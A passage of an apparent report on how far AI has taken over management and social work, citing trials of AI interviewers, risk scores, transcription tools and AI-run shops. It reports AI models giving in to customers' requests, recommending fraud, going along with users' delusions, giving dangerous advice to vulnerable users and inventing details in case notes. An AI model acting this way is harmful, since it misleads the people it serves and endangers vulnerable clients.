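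Nobody in these studies has to decide what the task is, either. In GDPval, experts considered the instructions for 89% of the graded tasks as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out things such as where in the files to find certain data, how to approach the problem and what the finished product should look like. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

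This probably matters more for management and social work than for most jobs. A director often has to notice a problem before anyone asks for a report on it. A child protection worker may start from a neighbour's call about shouting and have to decide which facts to look for. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at filling gaps from context and at asking questions when the answer could change the result. But the company illustrates this with examples instead of repeating the experiment.

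### The cost of checking

The scores also don't reflect how serious a mistake is, because a win-or-tie rate counts every loss the same. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts judge how bad GPT-5's work was when it lost. The experts most often found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of verdicts they found it better. In about 29% they found it unfit for use, including about 3% in which they said using it would have been catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or recommended fraud.

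GPT-5 lost about six comparisons out of ten, so nearly 2% of all its products would have been catastrophic. Someone who used it for ten documents a week would get a catastrophic one every five or six weeks. GPT-5.5 lost only about 15% of the time. If the same share of its losses were catastrophic, about one document in 220 would be. Nobody has published that share for newer models, and it may have changed.

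Someone therefore has to check the work, and this takes longer than one might think. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a public task takes an expert 404 minutes on average, and checking a model's version takes 109. They calculated what happens if the expert tries the model once and does the task by hand when the result isn't good enough. GPT-5 needed about 5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%, so the average time is

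5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, although the model alone is 90 times as fast as the expert. With GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%, the average time falls to about 175 minutes if a tie counts as good enough and nothing else changes. The expert would then finish 2.3 times as fast as without the model and spend more than 60% of those 175 minutes checking the model's output.

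Managers already spend much of their time judging other people's work, so checking a model's work is familiar to them. A social worker can check a letter about housing benefit in the same way. A grader in GDPval can compare a product with the reference files, but only someone who was in the home can tell whether a report on a home visit is true.

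## Where AI is used to manage people and what happened

Tests that grade samples of written work don't cover hiring, supervising or dismissing people, but employers and researchers have tried AI on all three. AI can now conduct a scripted job interview about as well as a recruiter, and ordinary software already tracks and directs a lot of work. Models that ran a whole business did much worse, mostly because they used poor judgment and tended to give in to people.

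### Hiring

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment with 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies. The experiment randomly assigned applicants who passed a first screening to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

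The main comparison, reported in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, covers the 53,660 eligible applications that went directly to either a human or an AI interviewer. Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of the applicants they interviewed themselves and 9.73% of those the AI interviewed. Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse on interview quality, offers and retention.

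The extra offers do not seem to have come from recruiters lowering their standards for people they had not met, which should have led to worse hires. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be in the job after a month. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

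The researchers attribute the gain to consistency. Applicants were evaluated by 131 recruiters, and differences in how that many people conduct the same interview make applicants harder to compare. The AI's interviews were more uniform and covered more topics on average, but the share that met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview was only slightly higher, at 42% against 39%. A manager who interviews three finalists for one post has much less to gain from consistency.

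Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Applicants interviewed by the AI and by humans rated the interview about equally, though the AI seemed less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% with human interviewers to 3.30% with the AI. In the AI group, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so checking used up some of the time saved, as it did with written work.

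This firm also gets much better feedback than most managers do. It fills many similar posts and learns within a month whether a new employee has stayed, whereas the company in the earlier example needed almost sixteen years to compare two hiring methods. But the experiment tested only whether AI can hold the conversation, since people still decided whom to hire.

A second experiment, *Better Together* (2025), followed applicants for technical jobs through an AI interview that graded their skills. Five months later, 23% of those who passed had a new job, compared with 21% of those who failed and 16% of those who never finished. Among shortlisted candidates, the figure was 41%. Passing the interview was therefore a weak predictor of finding work, but a new job on LinkedIn is a crude measure, and the study has no data on how well anyone performed after being hired.

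### Allocating and monitoring work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to automate or support managers' tasks, such as giving instructions, monitoring and evaluation. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of employers. According to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, the survey covered more than 6,000 firms in the United States, Japan and four European countries, and found that 90% of American firms and 79% of European ones use such tools.

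Those percentages are less dramatic than they look because they include ordinary programs for recording hours or assigning tasks. The kind of tool a firm uses matters more. According to the OECD, 32% of managers in Japan work for firms that use software to monitor workers, 25% for firms that use it to give instructions and only 11% for firms that use it to evaluate workers. Evaluation tools are very common only in the United States. The Japanese ranking fits the tacit knowledge explanation, since few managers can state the rules for judging an employee as easily as the rules for counting hours.

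The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that most of these systems assist managers and leave the decisions to them, but that work often still becomes more intense. Managers and workers describe the tools very differently. In the OECD survey, managers said the software improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction, although they worried about unclear accountability, logic they could not follow and workers' health. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points to worker surveys, cited in the OECD's own report, that found lower job satisfaction and trust, heavier workloads and more stress. In the Nordic countries, the effects were milder where workers had real influence over company decisions.

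Both groups may be right, because a schedule that suits the manager can exhaust the staff. But neither kind of survey measures whether decisions improved, and TUAC has an interest in stressing the harm. Constant monitoring seems to be common. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) cites a European survey in which 75% of the participating workers reported constant time tracking and two thirds reported that their employer monitored their communications and screens.

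### Feedback and coaching

Siliang Tong, Nan Jia, Xueming Luo and Zheng Fang separated the quality of AI feedback from workers' reactions to it in a field experiment, *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (2021). Some employees received performance feedback that an AI generated from records of their work, and others received feedback from human managers. The researchers also varied what employees believed about its source. The AI's feedback improved performance more than the managers' did, but employees performed worse when they learned that it came from an AI. This drop was smaller for people who had been with the company longer.

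In *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (2021), Luo and colleagues found that agents in the middle of the sales ranking gained most from an AI coach. The weakest agents gained less because the coach gave them more feedback than they could absorb, and the strongest gained less because they disliked taking advice from a machine. Results were best when human managers passed on the AI's feedback.

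So machines could find the mistakes in an employee's sales calls before large language models were in wide use, and the harder part was getting the employee to accept the correction. AI and people also divided the work in job interviews, but there the AI took over the conversation and people kept the evaluation. The applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment also knew that they were talking to an AI, yet they did well. Perhaps people resent criticism from a machine more than questions from one. But the experiment had no group that didn't know about the AI, so it can't show how disclosure affected the results.

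### Leading a group

Leadership is hard to test because a team's results also depend on its members. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, addressed this by having each of 249 leaders lead six groups of people and six groups of AI agents. In each group, the leader and three followers had to solve a puzzle, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Each had too few clues to solve it alone, so the leader had to question the others, manage the time and decide.

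Leaders who did well with people usually did well with AI agents too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. When Weidmann and colleagues controlled for skills that might have helped with both, such as solving puzzles and typing fast, the corrected correlation was 0.69. Good leaders asked more questions, and their groups took turns more often, but talking more did not help.

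This experiment shows that AI agents can stand in for followers when the leader's job is to get information out of them. All the leaders were people, so it does not show that a model can lead. Emotion seemed to matter less with AI followers. Leaders who used more positive language had more success with human groups, but not with AI ones. The ability to read emotions correlated with success at 0.45 in human groups and 0.37 in AI groups, though that difference could be chance.

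The results also make it harder to apply Erdil's theory to management. A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and one a standard deviation below average solved 10%. Under the theory, such a wide gap suggests that management will be automated early. But the ability to read emotions helped to predict who led well, and because that skill is partly very old, it suggests late automation. Weidmann and colleagues have not yet checked whether their test predicts success in real management jobs.

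### Running a business

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first of the two phases described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people refilled the fridge. Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused to order harmful goods, but it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

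Many of the mistakes were elementary. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up the price. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it offered them again within days.

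In the second phase, newer models ran the shop with better tools, such as a list of what each item had cost, and the shop rarely had a losing week. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote was one of the most useful changes. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that Claudius and the chief executive ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses.

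Andon Labs then put a model in charge of human employees. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) describes an agent at Andon Labs' café that likewise advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

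In August, Luna became the first AI manager known to have dismissed an employee, though people at Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna had only given warnings and arranged more training. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

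By September the shop had spent $40,000 of its $100,000, and its sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate the rest would last another seven or eight months, though some of the spending was presumably on one-off opening costs. The loss is less informative than the individual errors, because new shops often lose money and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

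| Kind of error | Anthropic's office shop | Andon Labs' shop and café |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | With sales of $2,649.20, the AI chief executive put the gap to a $15,000 target at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80 | None reported |
| Memory and facts | Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Lost track of its own attendance policy |
| Perception | Not tested, since it worked by text | Took a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster, and "Olipop" for "lollipop" |
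| Judgment | Sold goods below cost; was ready to sign an onion contract of a kind that US law bans | Ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove |
| Social | Gave in to requests for discounts; believed without evidence that a vote had made an employee its chief executive | Kept giving warnings long after a human boss would have acted |

The arithmetic error was $63.55, and the worst losses had nothing to do with arithmetic. This fits Moravec's map fairly well. The egg order, which Willison (2026) quotes from Andon Labs' account of the café, shows a lack of common sense, which Moravec also thought was hard for machines.

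Anthropic's simpler explanation for the social errors is that developers train models to be helpful, so Claudius behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic suggested rewarding sound business decisions in training, which might fix this. Its employees were also trying to trick Claudius for fun, which few shopkeepers experience. But staff at any company ask for exceptions, and Luna's patience with the late employee looks like the same weakness.

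Luna's employees disagreed about working under an AI manager. Some called it "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Felix Carson, a clerk, called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. But he also said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended.

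### Cuts to management layers

Some large companies have removed managers while talking about AI, but have not always given consistent reasons. In October 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that the company needed fewer layers. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for the moment, but by culture. Jassy had already told Amazon's departments in September 2024 to raise the ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15%.

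Google made a similar change but talked less about AI. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had 35% fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier, and that many of the former managers had stayed on without managing anyone.

These statements show what the companies wanted, but not how much of the managers' work AI had taken over. Companies also have a reason to mention AI, since it makes job cuts sound like progress. A test would compare teams that lost a manager and gained AI tools with teams that only lost a manager.

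AI could reduce the number of managers even if it can't do the whole job. Suppose a company has 4,096 workers and each manager supervises eight people. It needs 512 supervisors, 64 managers above them, 8 above those and one at the top, or 585 in all. If software for schedules, reports and monitoring lets each manager supervise sixteen people, the company needs 256, 16 and 1, or 273. That removes more than half of the managers and one of the four layers. People would still handle every difficult conversation, and each remaining manager would have twice as many.

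### What keeps a person in the post

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Directors must take reasonable care over their decisions and put the company's interests before their own. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or employees, or from outside experts. An AI model may not count as any of these, so a director who follows a model's advice without checking it may be taking a personal risk.

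Laws on using AI to manage people vary. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In California, the 2025 "No Robo Bosses" bill would have required human oversight of promotions, discipline and dismissals (Fortune, 2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

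The courts have still given employers a reason to be careful. The University of Miami Business Law Review's *From Hire to Fire* describes Mobley v. Workday, in which a man over forty applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. He argues that the software's screening discriminates by race, age and disability, and the court let the case go ahead as a nationwide collective action. The article also notes that dismissal by a machine can lead to wrongful termination claims.

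A person may sign a decision without having made it. Fortune reported in July 2025 that managers were asking chatbots for help with personnel decisions and few companies gave them proper training or rules. The law may therefore keep managers in their posts while they rely on a model for much of the thinking, which is close to what Erdil expects for senior management.

Authority also depends on whether people accept it. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that judges edits to Wikipedia and sometimes overrules the people who made them. Contributors objected during Wikipedia's approval process, and the developers refined the program's rules, limited its powers and set up formal ways to challenge its decisions. Job applicants also seem to want AI decisions to be open to review. Two studies in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* found that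 applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the company if a human manager then reviewed the decision.

Someone must also take the blame when a business fails. In *On Running a Real Business*, a page on Andon Market's website, the AI Luna promises that if the shop fails, "it's my failure". But Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, whose pay is guaranteed so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgment alone. Luna risks nothing by making the promise, because a model has no savings, job or reputation to lose.

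None of these obstacles depends on how hard a task is for a machine, so Moravec's paradox doesn't predict them. A better model would not remove the rule about directors, though it might lead legislators to change it.

### Which management tasks moved first

Software first took over recording hours and assigning tasks. AI has since done well in trials where it gave feedback on sales calls or conducted scripted interviews, but people still make most hiring and firing decisions. No model in these trials has run a business well without a lot of human help.

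Neither Moravec nor Erdil would lead one to expect this order. Job interviews belong on one of Moravec's peaks, yet AI matched recruiters at them while it was still making mistakes such as ordering eggs for a café without a stove. The tasks that moved to AI also belong mostly to supervisors and recruiters, not to the senior managers Erdil had in mind. The closest thing to a test of senior management was the AI chief executive in Anthropic's office, which was of little use. But that test involved a few vending machines and a model from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model would plan for a large company.

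The feedback explanation fits better. An employee arrives on time or doesn't, a sales call ends with or without a sale, and the recruitment firm knows within a month who has stayed. Cost probably matters too, since it was the main reason firms in the OECD survey gave for not adopting these tools. Building an AI interviewer pays off for a company that asks tens of thousands of applicants the same questions. But a company chooses a new head of department only once every few years, and it would have to explain the whole situation to the model each time.

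## Where AI is used in social work and what happened

Social workers use AI mainly to write up conversations and to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The writing tools have spread quickly through British councils, and staff like them, but there is little independent evidence of how often they make mistakes. The risk scores used to screen abuse reports are older and much simpler. In randomized trials they seem to have helped children, even where social workers did not follow them.

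### Writing up conversations

AI transcription tools record a conversation, transcribe it and draft a summary or an assessment. Newcastle City Council uses one called Magic Notes. Staff can check and edit each draft before they copy it into the client's file, and the council does not use the tool to make decisions. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that social workers spend only around 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, and that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025.

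Several councils have published results from pilots of Magic Notes. The figures below come from Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, Digital Watch's *AI software enhances social workers’ engagement* on Swindon, Social Work Today's *AI Slashes Admin Time in Half for Ealing Council*, Coram (2025) on Kingston, and Khub's *Supporting Adult Social Services*.

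| Pilot | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Somerset, 20 staff in children's services | About 11 hours a week for each practitioner; 46% less time on administration overall |
| Swindon, 19 social workers | Over 60% less time on administration |
| Ealing, 150 meetings | 48% less time on administration |
| Kingston | Notes and assessments 50–60% faster; write-ups of supervision meetings cut from 40 minutes to under 10 |
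| Khub's example, adult services | About eight hours a week for each social worker |

The percentage savings in Somerset and Ealing are similar, but the hours saved appear to differ. If Somerset's 11 hours were 46% of a practitioner's administrative time, that practitioner had been spending about 24 hours a week on administration. Staff in Ealing had spent just over a quarter of their week on it, so a 48% cut would save them about four and a half hours in a 37-hour week. Staff in Somerset reported their own savings, and the article on Ealing reads like an advertisement. Parker says that councils short of resources have moved quickly, with light pilots, and that independent, systematic evaluations are missing.

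Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026). Most were enthusiastic about the tool. Some used it in internal meetings or dictated notes to it between appointments, and some chose not to use it with certain families. But they had also caught serious errors, including gibberish in place of names and a summary that falsely reported suicidal thoughts. The interviews don't establish how often such errors happen.

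The accuracy figures from the pilots don't answer that either. Kingston reported accuracy of over 96%. If this is the share of words transcribed correctly, as such figures usually are, an hour's conversation of 8,000 words could still contain about 300 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse the meaning of what a parent said. The summary can also be wrong even if the transcript is perfect.

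Someone therefore has to read the drafts. Some of the social workers spent a few minutes checking, and others spent hours. If a social worker saves eight hours a week but spends half an hour checking each of ten drafts, the net saving is three hours.

Checking also gets harder with time, because some tools delete the recording within 30 days by default. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning about this from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE. If a council tells a family court that a parent spoke of suicide and the parent denies it, the court has nothing to consult once the recording is deleted. A parent could also dispute an accurate record, knowing that nobody can prove it right.

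Lefley adds that the models fill in gaps where the sound is poor or there is a long silence. Guessing at these points is particularly bad because a silence may be the most important part of an interview, for example when a social worker asks a mother who else lives in the flat and she doesn't answer.

Even so, the tools may help social workers notice such things. Claire Padget, a social worker in Croydon, told Social Care Today that Magic Notes let her make more eye contact and watch people's body language and faces. This division of labour roughly fits the tests of social skill, in which models did well with text and badly at following who was attending to what. However, Kingston found limitations for people with low verbal skills, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*.

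### Scoring the risk to a child

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year, and staff often have only minutes to decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its call screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses the county's linked records to estimate the risk that a child will be removed from home, and shows a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores it recommends an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override the recommendation.

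*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how screeners worked before that. They could look up much the same records but had little guidance on how to use them, and they never learned what happened to the families whose cases they had passed on or turned away. The lack of feedback that makes this judgment hard for a machine to learn had also made it hard for people, though a model trained on old cases has at least some record of how they ended.

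Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send referrals for investigation when they involved Black children than when they involved White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, and narrowed the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. False alarms and missed cases, judged by later removals, became less common for both groups. Most of these findings come from comparing the years before and after 2016, and two of the three authors lead a research programme on such tools, so a randomized trial would be more convincing.

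Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together* (not the hiring study of the same name), ran a randomized trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new referrals. The teams could see the tool's score for a random half of households. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers followed them through statewide hospital records.

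The tool is a logistic regression, a statistical method much older than language models, and its developers trained it on about 500,000 past referrals. It estimates whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years, mostly from the household's history with the agency, and it has no access to the new allegation. Given one child who was later removed and one who wasn't, it ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time. Children with the top score had a 48% chance of removal.

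Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about one fewer for every 29 children (0.034 per child). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant at the usual threshold. All six components fell.

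The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so they did not get this result by following the score. Grimon and Mills think the score reduced the work of going through a family's history, which let the teams give more attention to the new allegation and to what had changed at home. Their analysis of the teams' notes supports this, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the result.

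Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed discussions of 207 referrals in another Colorado county, where some teams had a score. They found only two decisions that a high score had changed. Social workers welcomed scores that agreed with them and called those in the middle "useless". When a score disagreed with them, they explained it away, usually by pointing out that it relied on old history or missed the circumstances. In one case they attributed a high score to alcohol, although the parents had been sober for two weeks.

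Both findings can be true. In the transcribed meetings, teams were told to discuss the case and reach a view before looking at the score. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams looked at the score after someone read out the allegation, and then deliberated. A score can steer the discussion if people see it beforehand, but afterwards it can only contradict their view. But the studies differ in other ways too. The tool in the transcribed meetings was new, and staff knew little about it.

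A second large trial suggests that some agencies do act on the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and reports of maltreatment fell afterwards. Some of that fall may have happened because the children no longer lived at home. Neither trial found that scores widened racial gaps.

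Disagreement with a score can also be useful. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention an earlier study of a period when a technical fault gave some Allegheny screeners incorrect scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases. Experience also matters. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of an abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to refer a case for investigation at the same score.

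### How far anyone can predict a child's life

Other research suggests a limit on how accurate such scores can become. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15 for children in a long-running American study, including their school grades and whether their families had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering the children's lives from birth to age nine.

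The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables that the organizers had chosen in advance did almost as well as the best machine learning models.

Predicting these families' outcomes is a good candidate for Narayanan's quadrant of tasks that are hard for both people and machines, though this isn't proven because no social workers made the same forecasts. In 2024 some of the same researchers interviewed 40 of the families and traced part of the failure to circumstances that the survey had missed or measured badly. A more powerful model could not recover those from the same data. A Danish team later trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on registry records of about six million people, and it predicted deaths within four years better than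 older methods. But death is a different kind of outcome from an eviction or a child's grades, and Denmark's registers are unusually complete.

A risk score can be useful even when it predicts individual lives badly. A rough ranking helps an agency that can visit only some families decide which ones to consider most carefully, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding what to do about any one child.

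### Exam questions and counselling

Most American states require social workers to pass a multiple-choice licensing exam. Bryan Victor and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT did well enough on practice questions to pass. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is out of date. It was never strong evidence that ChatGPT could do social work, because exam questions, like tests of emotional intelligence, supply the facts and the options.

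Counselling is a better test of whether a model can talk with clients. In a 2017 trial, Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave 70 young adults either Woebot, a largely scripted chatbot, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks the Woebot group reported fewer symptoms of depression.

In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point depression scale fell by about 6 points after four weeks for those who used the chatbot, and by less than 3 points for those on a waiting list. Users rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

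The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list. It shows that Therabot was better than nothing for a month or two, while staff watched over the conversations, but not that it was as good as a person. Chatbots without close supervision have done worse. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues found that several models went along with users' delusions, and that some supplied dangerous information when a user who had hinted at suicide asked for it.

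Therapy overlaps with social work most in the United States, where many clinical social workers are therapists, so these trials bear directly on their work. They are much less relevant to a hospital social worker trying to find a care home place, or a child protection worker whose client never asked for help. The participants had volunteered and were talking about their own feelings. A parent under investigation has reasons to hide things, and the person most at risk may be a baby who isn't part of the conversation.

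### Visits, legal powers and blame

People still make the family visits when these tools are used. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it, whatever score the tool gives. The investigator goes to the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to finish. Only a court can then order the child's removal. In England, the Children Act 1989 requires a council to make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering significant harm, and to try to see the child unless it already knows enough. In an emergency, the police can take a child to safety without a court order for up to 72 hours.

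These rules limited the trial that Grimon and Mills could design. They would have liked to compare social workers with the score alone, but law and practice didn't allow it. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, yet the agency must investigate. A child with a long history might get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them. The researchers estimated from the trial data that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone.

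A parent who knows that the council could go to court over their child may not feel free to refuse consent for a recorder. A camera that followed the social worker from room to room would make this problem worse, though it might also capture evidence that never reaches the written file.

Parker found that social workers take full responsibility for what the transcription tools write. They do so despite little training or guidance, according to an article summarized in Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. Company directors are similarly responsible when they rely on a model, but they can usually check its figures against the accounts, while a social worker checking the record of a visit may have only memory to go on.

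Moravec's map fits both ends of this list of tasks, since models now do much of the writing and nobody has automated the home visit. It fits the middle badly, because risk scores arrived in 2016 and a counselling chatbot was trialled in 2017, years before models were writing up visits, even though note-taking looks like the most clerical task. The feedback explanation also fits badly, because it implies that judgments about a child's safety would be automated very late.

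Developers could build the scores early because they chose the easier task of predicting a decision already on file and left the judgment to the team. Woebot could also come early because it mostly followed a script. Automating the write-up of a visit had to wait for models that could handle whatever a family said. These dates depend on how much of each task developers tried to automate, which Moravec's paradox does not cover.

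### Who gets the saved time

British ministers promote transcription tools by promising more time with clients. The government's November 2026 press release on new guidance for social care in England is titled *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*. Most of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study felt that the saved time was theirs to use. One team leader thought this could change if councils responded with larger caseloads or quicker appointments.

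A social worker who has 16 families and spends 20% of a 37-hour week (7.4 hours) on face-to-face contact has roughly 28 minutes a week for each family. If a tool saves eight hours a week and all of them go to face-to-face contact, each family gets about 58 minutes. If the council instead raises the caseload until the week is full again, the social worker has about 20 families, and each still gets about 28 minutes.

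The second choice isn't necessarily worse, since the four extra families might otherwise have waited months to see anyone. Kingston found a third use for the time it saved, turning it into money for prevention services, which may help people who never meet a social worker. Solihull council expected the tool it piloted to increase capacity and improve staff wellbeing (CIPFA, *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*), and extra capacity could mean longer visits or more clients. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that assessments of the tools have prioritised efficiency over outcomes for people, so we can't tell from the hours they count as saved which of these choices councils have made.

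## Whether jobs have changed in the predicted order

To judge whether automation is reaching jobs in the order the paradox predicts, we need forecasts with dates and employment figures from later years, because trials in single agencies and firms can't show that order. Two well-known forecasts, from 1994 and 2013, named nearly opposite sets of jobs as at risk, and each has turned out partly right.

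### Gardeners, receptionists and cooks

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker turned Moravec's observation into a forecast about jobs. Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard." A four-year-old can recognize a face, lift a pencil, walk across a room and answer a question, but Pinker counted these among the hardest engineering problems ever attempted. He therefore predicted that the next generation of machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come."

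Three decades after Pinker's prediction, people still do nearly all gardening and restaurant cooking. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) places grounds maintenance workers in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI and restaurant cooks in the next fifth. Pinker was wrong about receptionists, because much of their work is answering questions, which machines could do before they could reliably lift things. Phone menus and websites had taken over part of that work long before language models. US employment of switchboard operators, who do the telephone part of a receptionist's job, fell by 47% between 2019 and 2024.

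The people Pinker thought were in danger mostly still have their jobs. Many American parole boards now consult a risk score, but people still sit on the boards and vote, just as social workers still decide which families to investigate. In the same five years, employment of management analysts rose by 26% and that of personal financial advisors by 29%. These jobs differ somewhat from a stock analyst's, but both consist largely of analysis.

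Frey and Osborne's 2013 list almost reverses Pinker's forecast. It gives receptionists and restaurant cooks a 0.96 probability of computerisation and landscaping workers 0.95, but financial analysts only 0.23 and petroleum engineers 0.16. So far Pinker has been more accurate on gardeners and cooks, and Frey and Osborne on the other jobs.

### Frey and Osborne's risks and what happened by 2024

For the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady and colleagues compared such forecasts with official figures. They took the 80 occupations with the highest and lowest scores in Tomlinson's study of Copilot conversations and matched 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They classed a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk and one below 0.3 as low risk, then compared employment and wages in 2019 and 2024. The medians in the table come from the paper's figures for each occupation.

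| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change | Occupations that shrank | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 | +21% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 | +22% |

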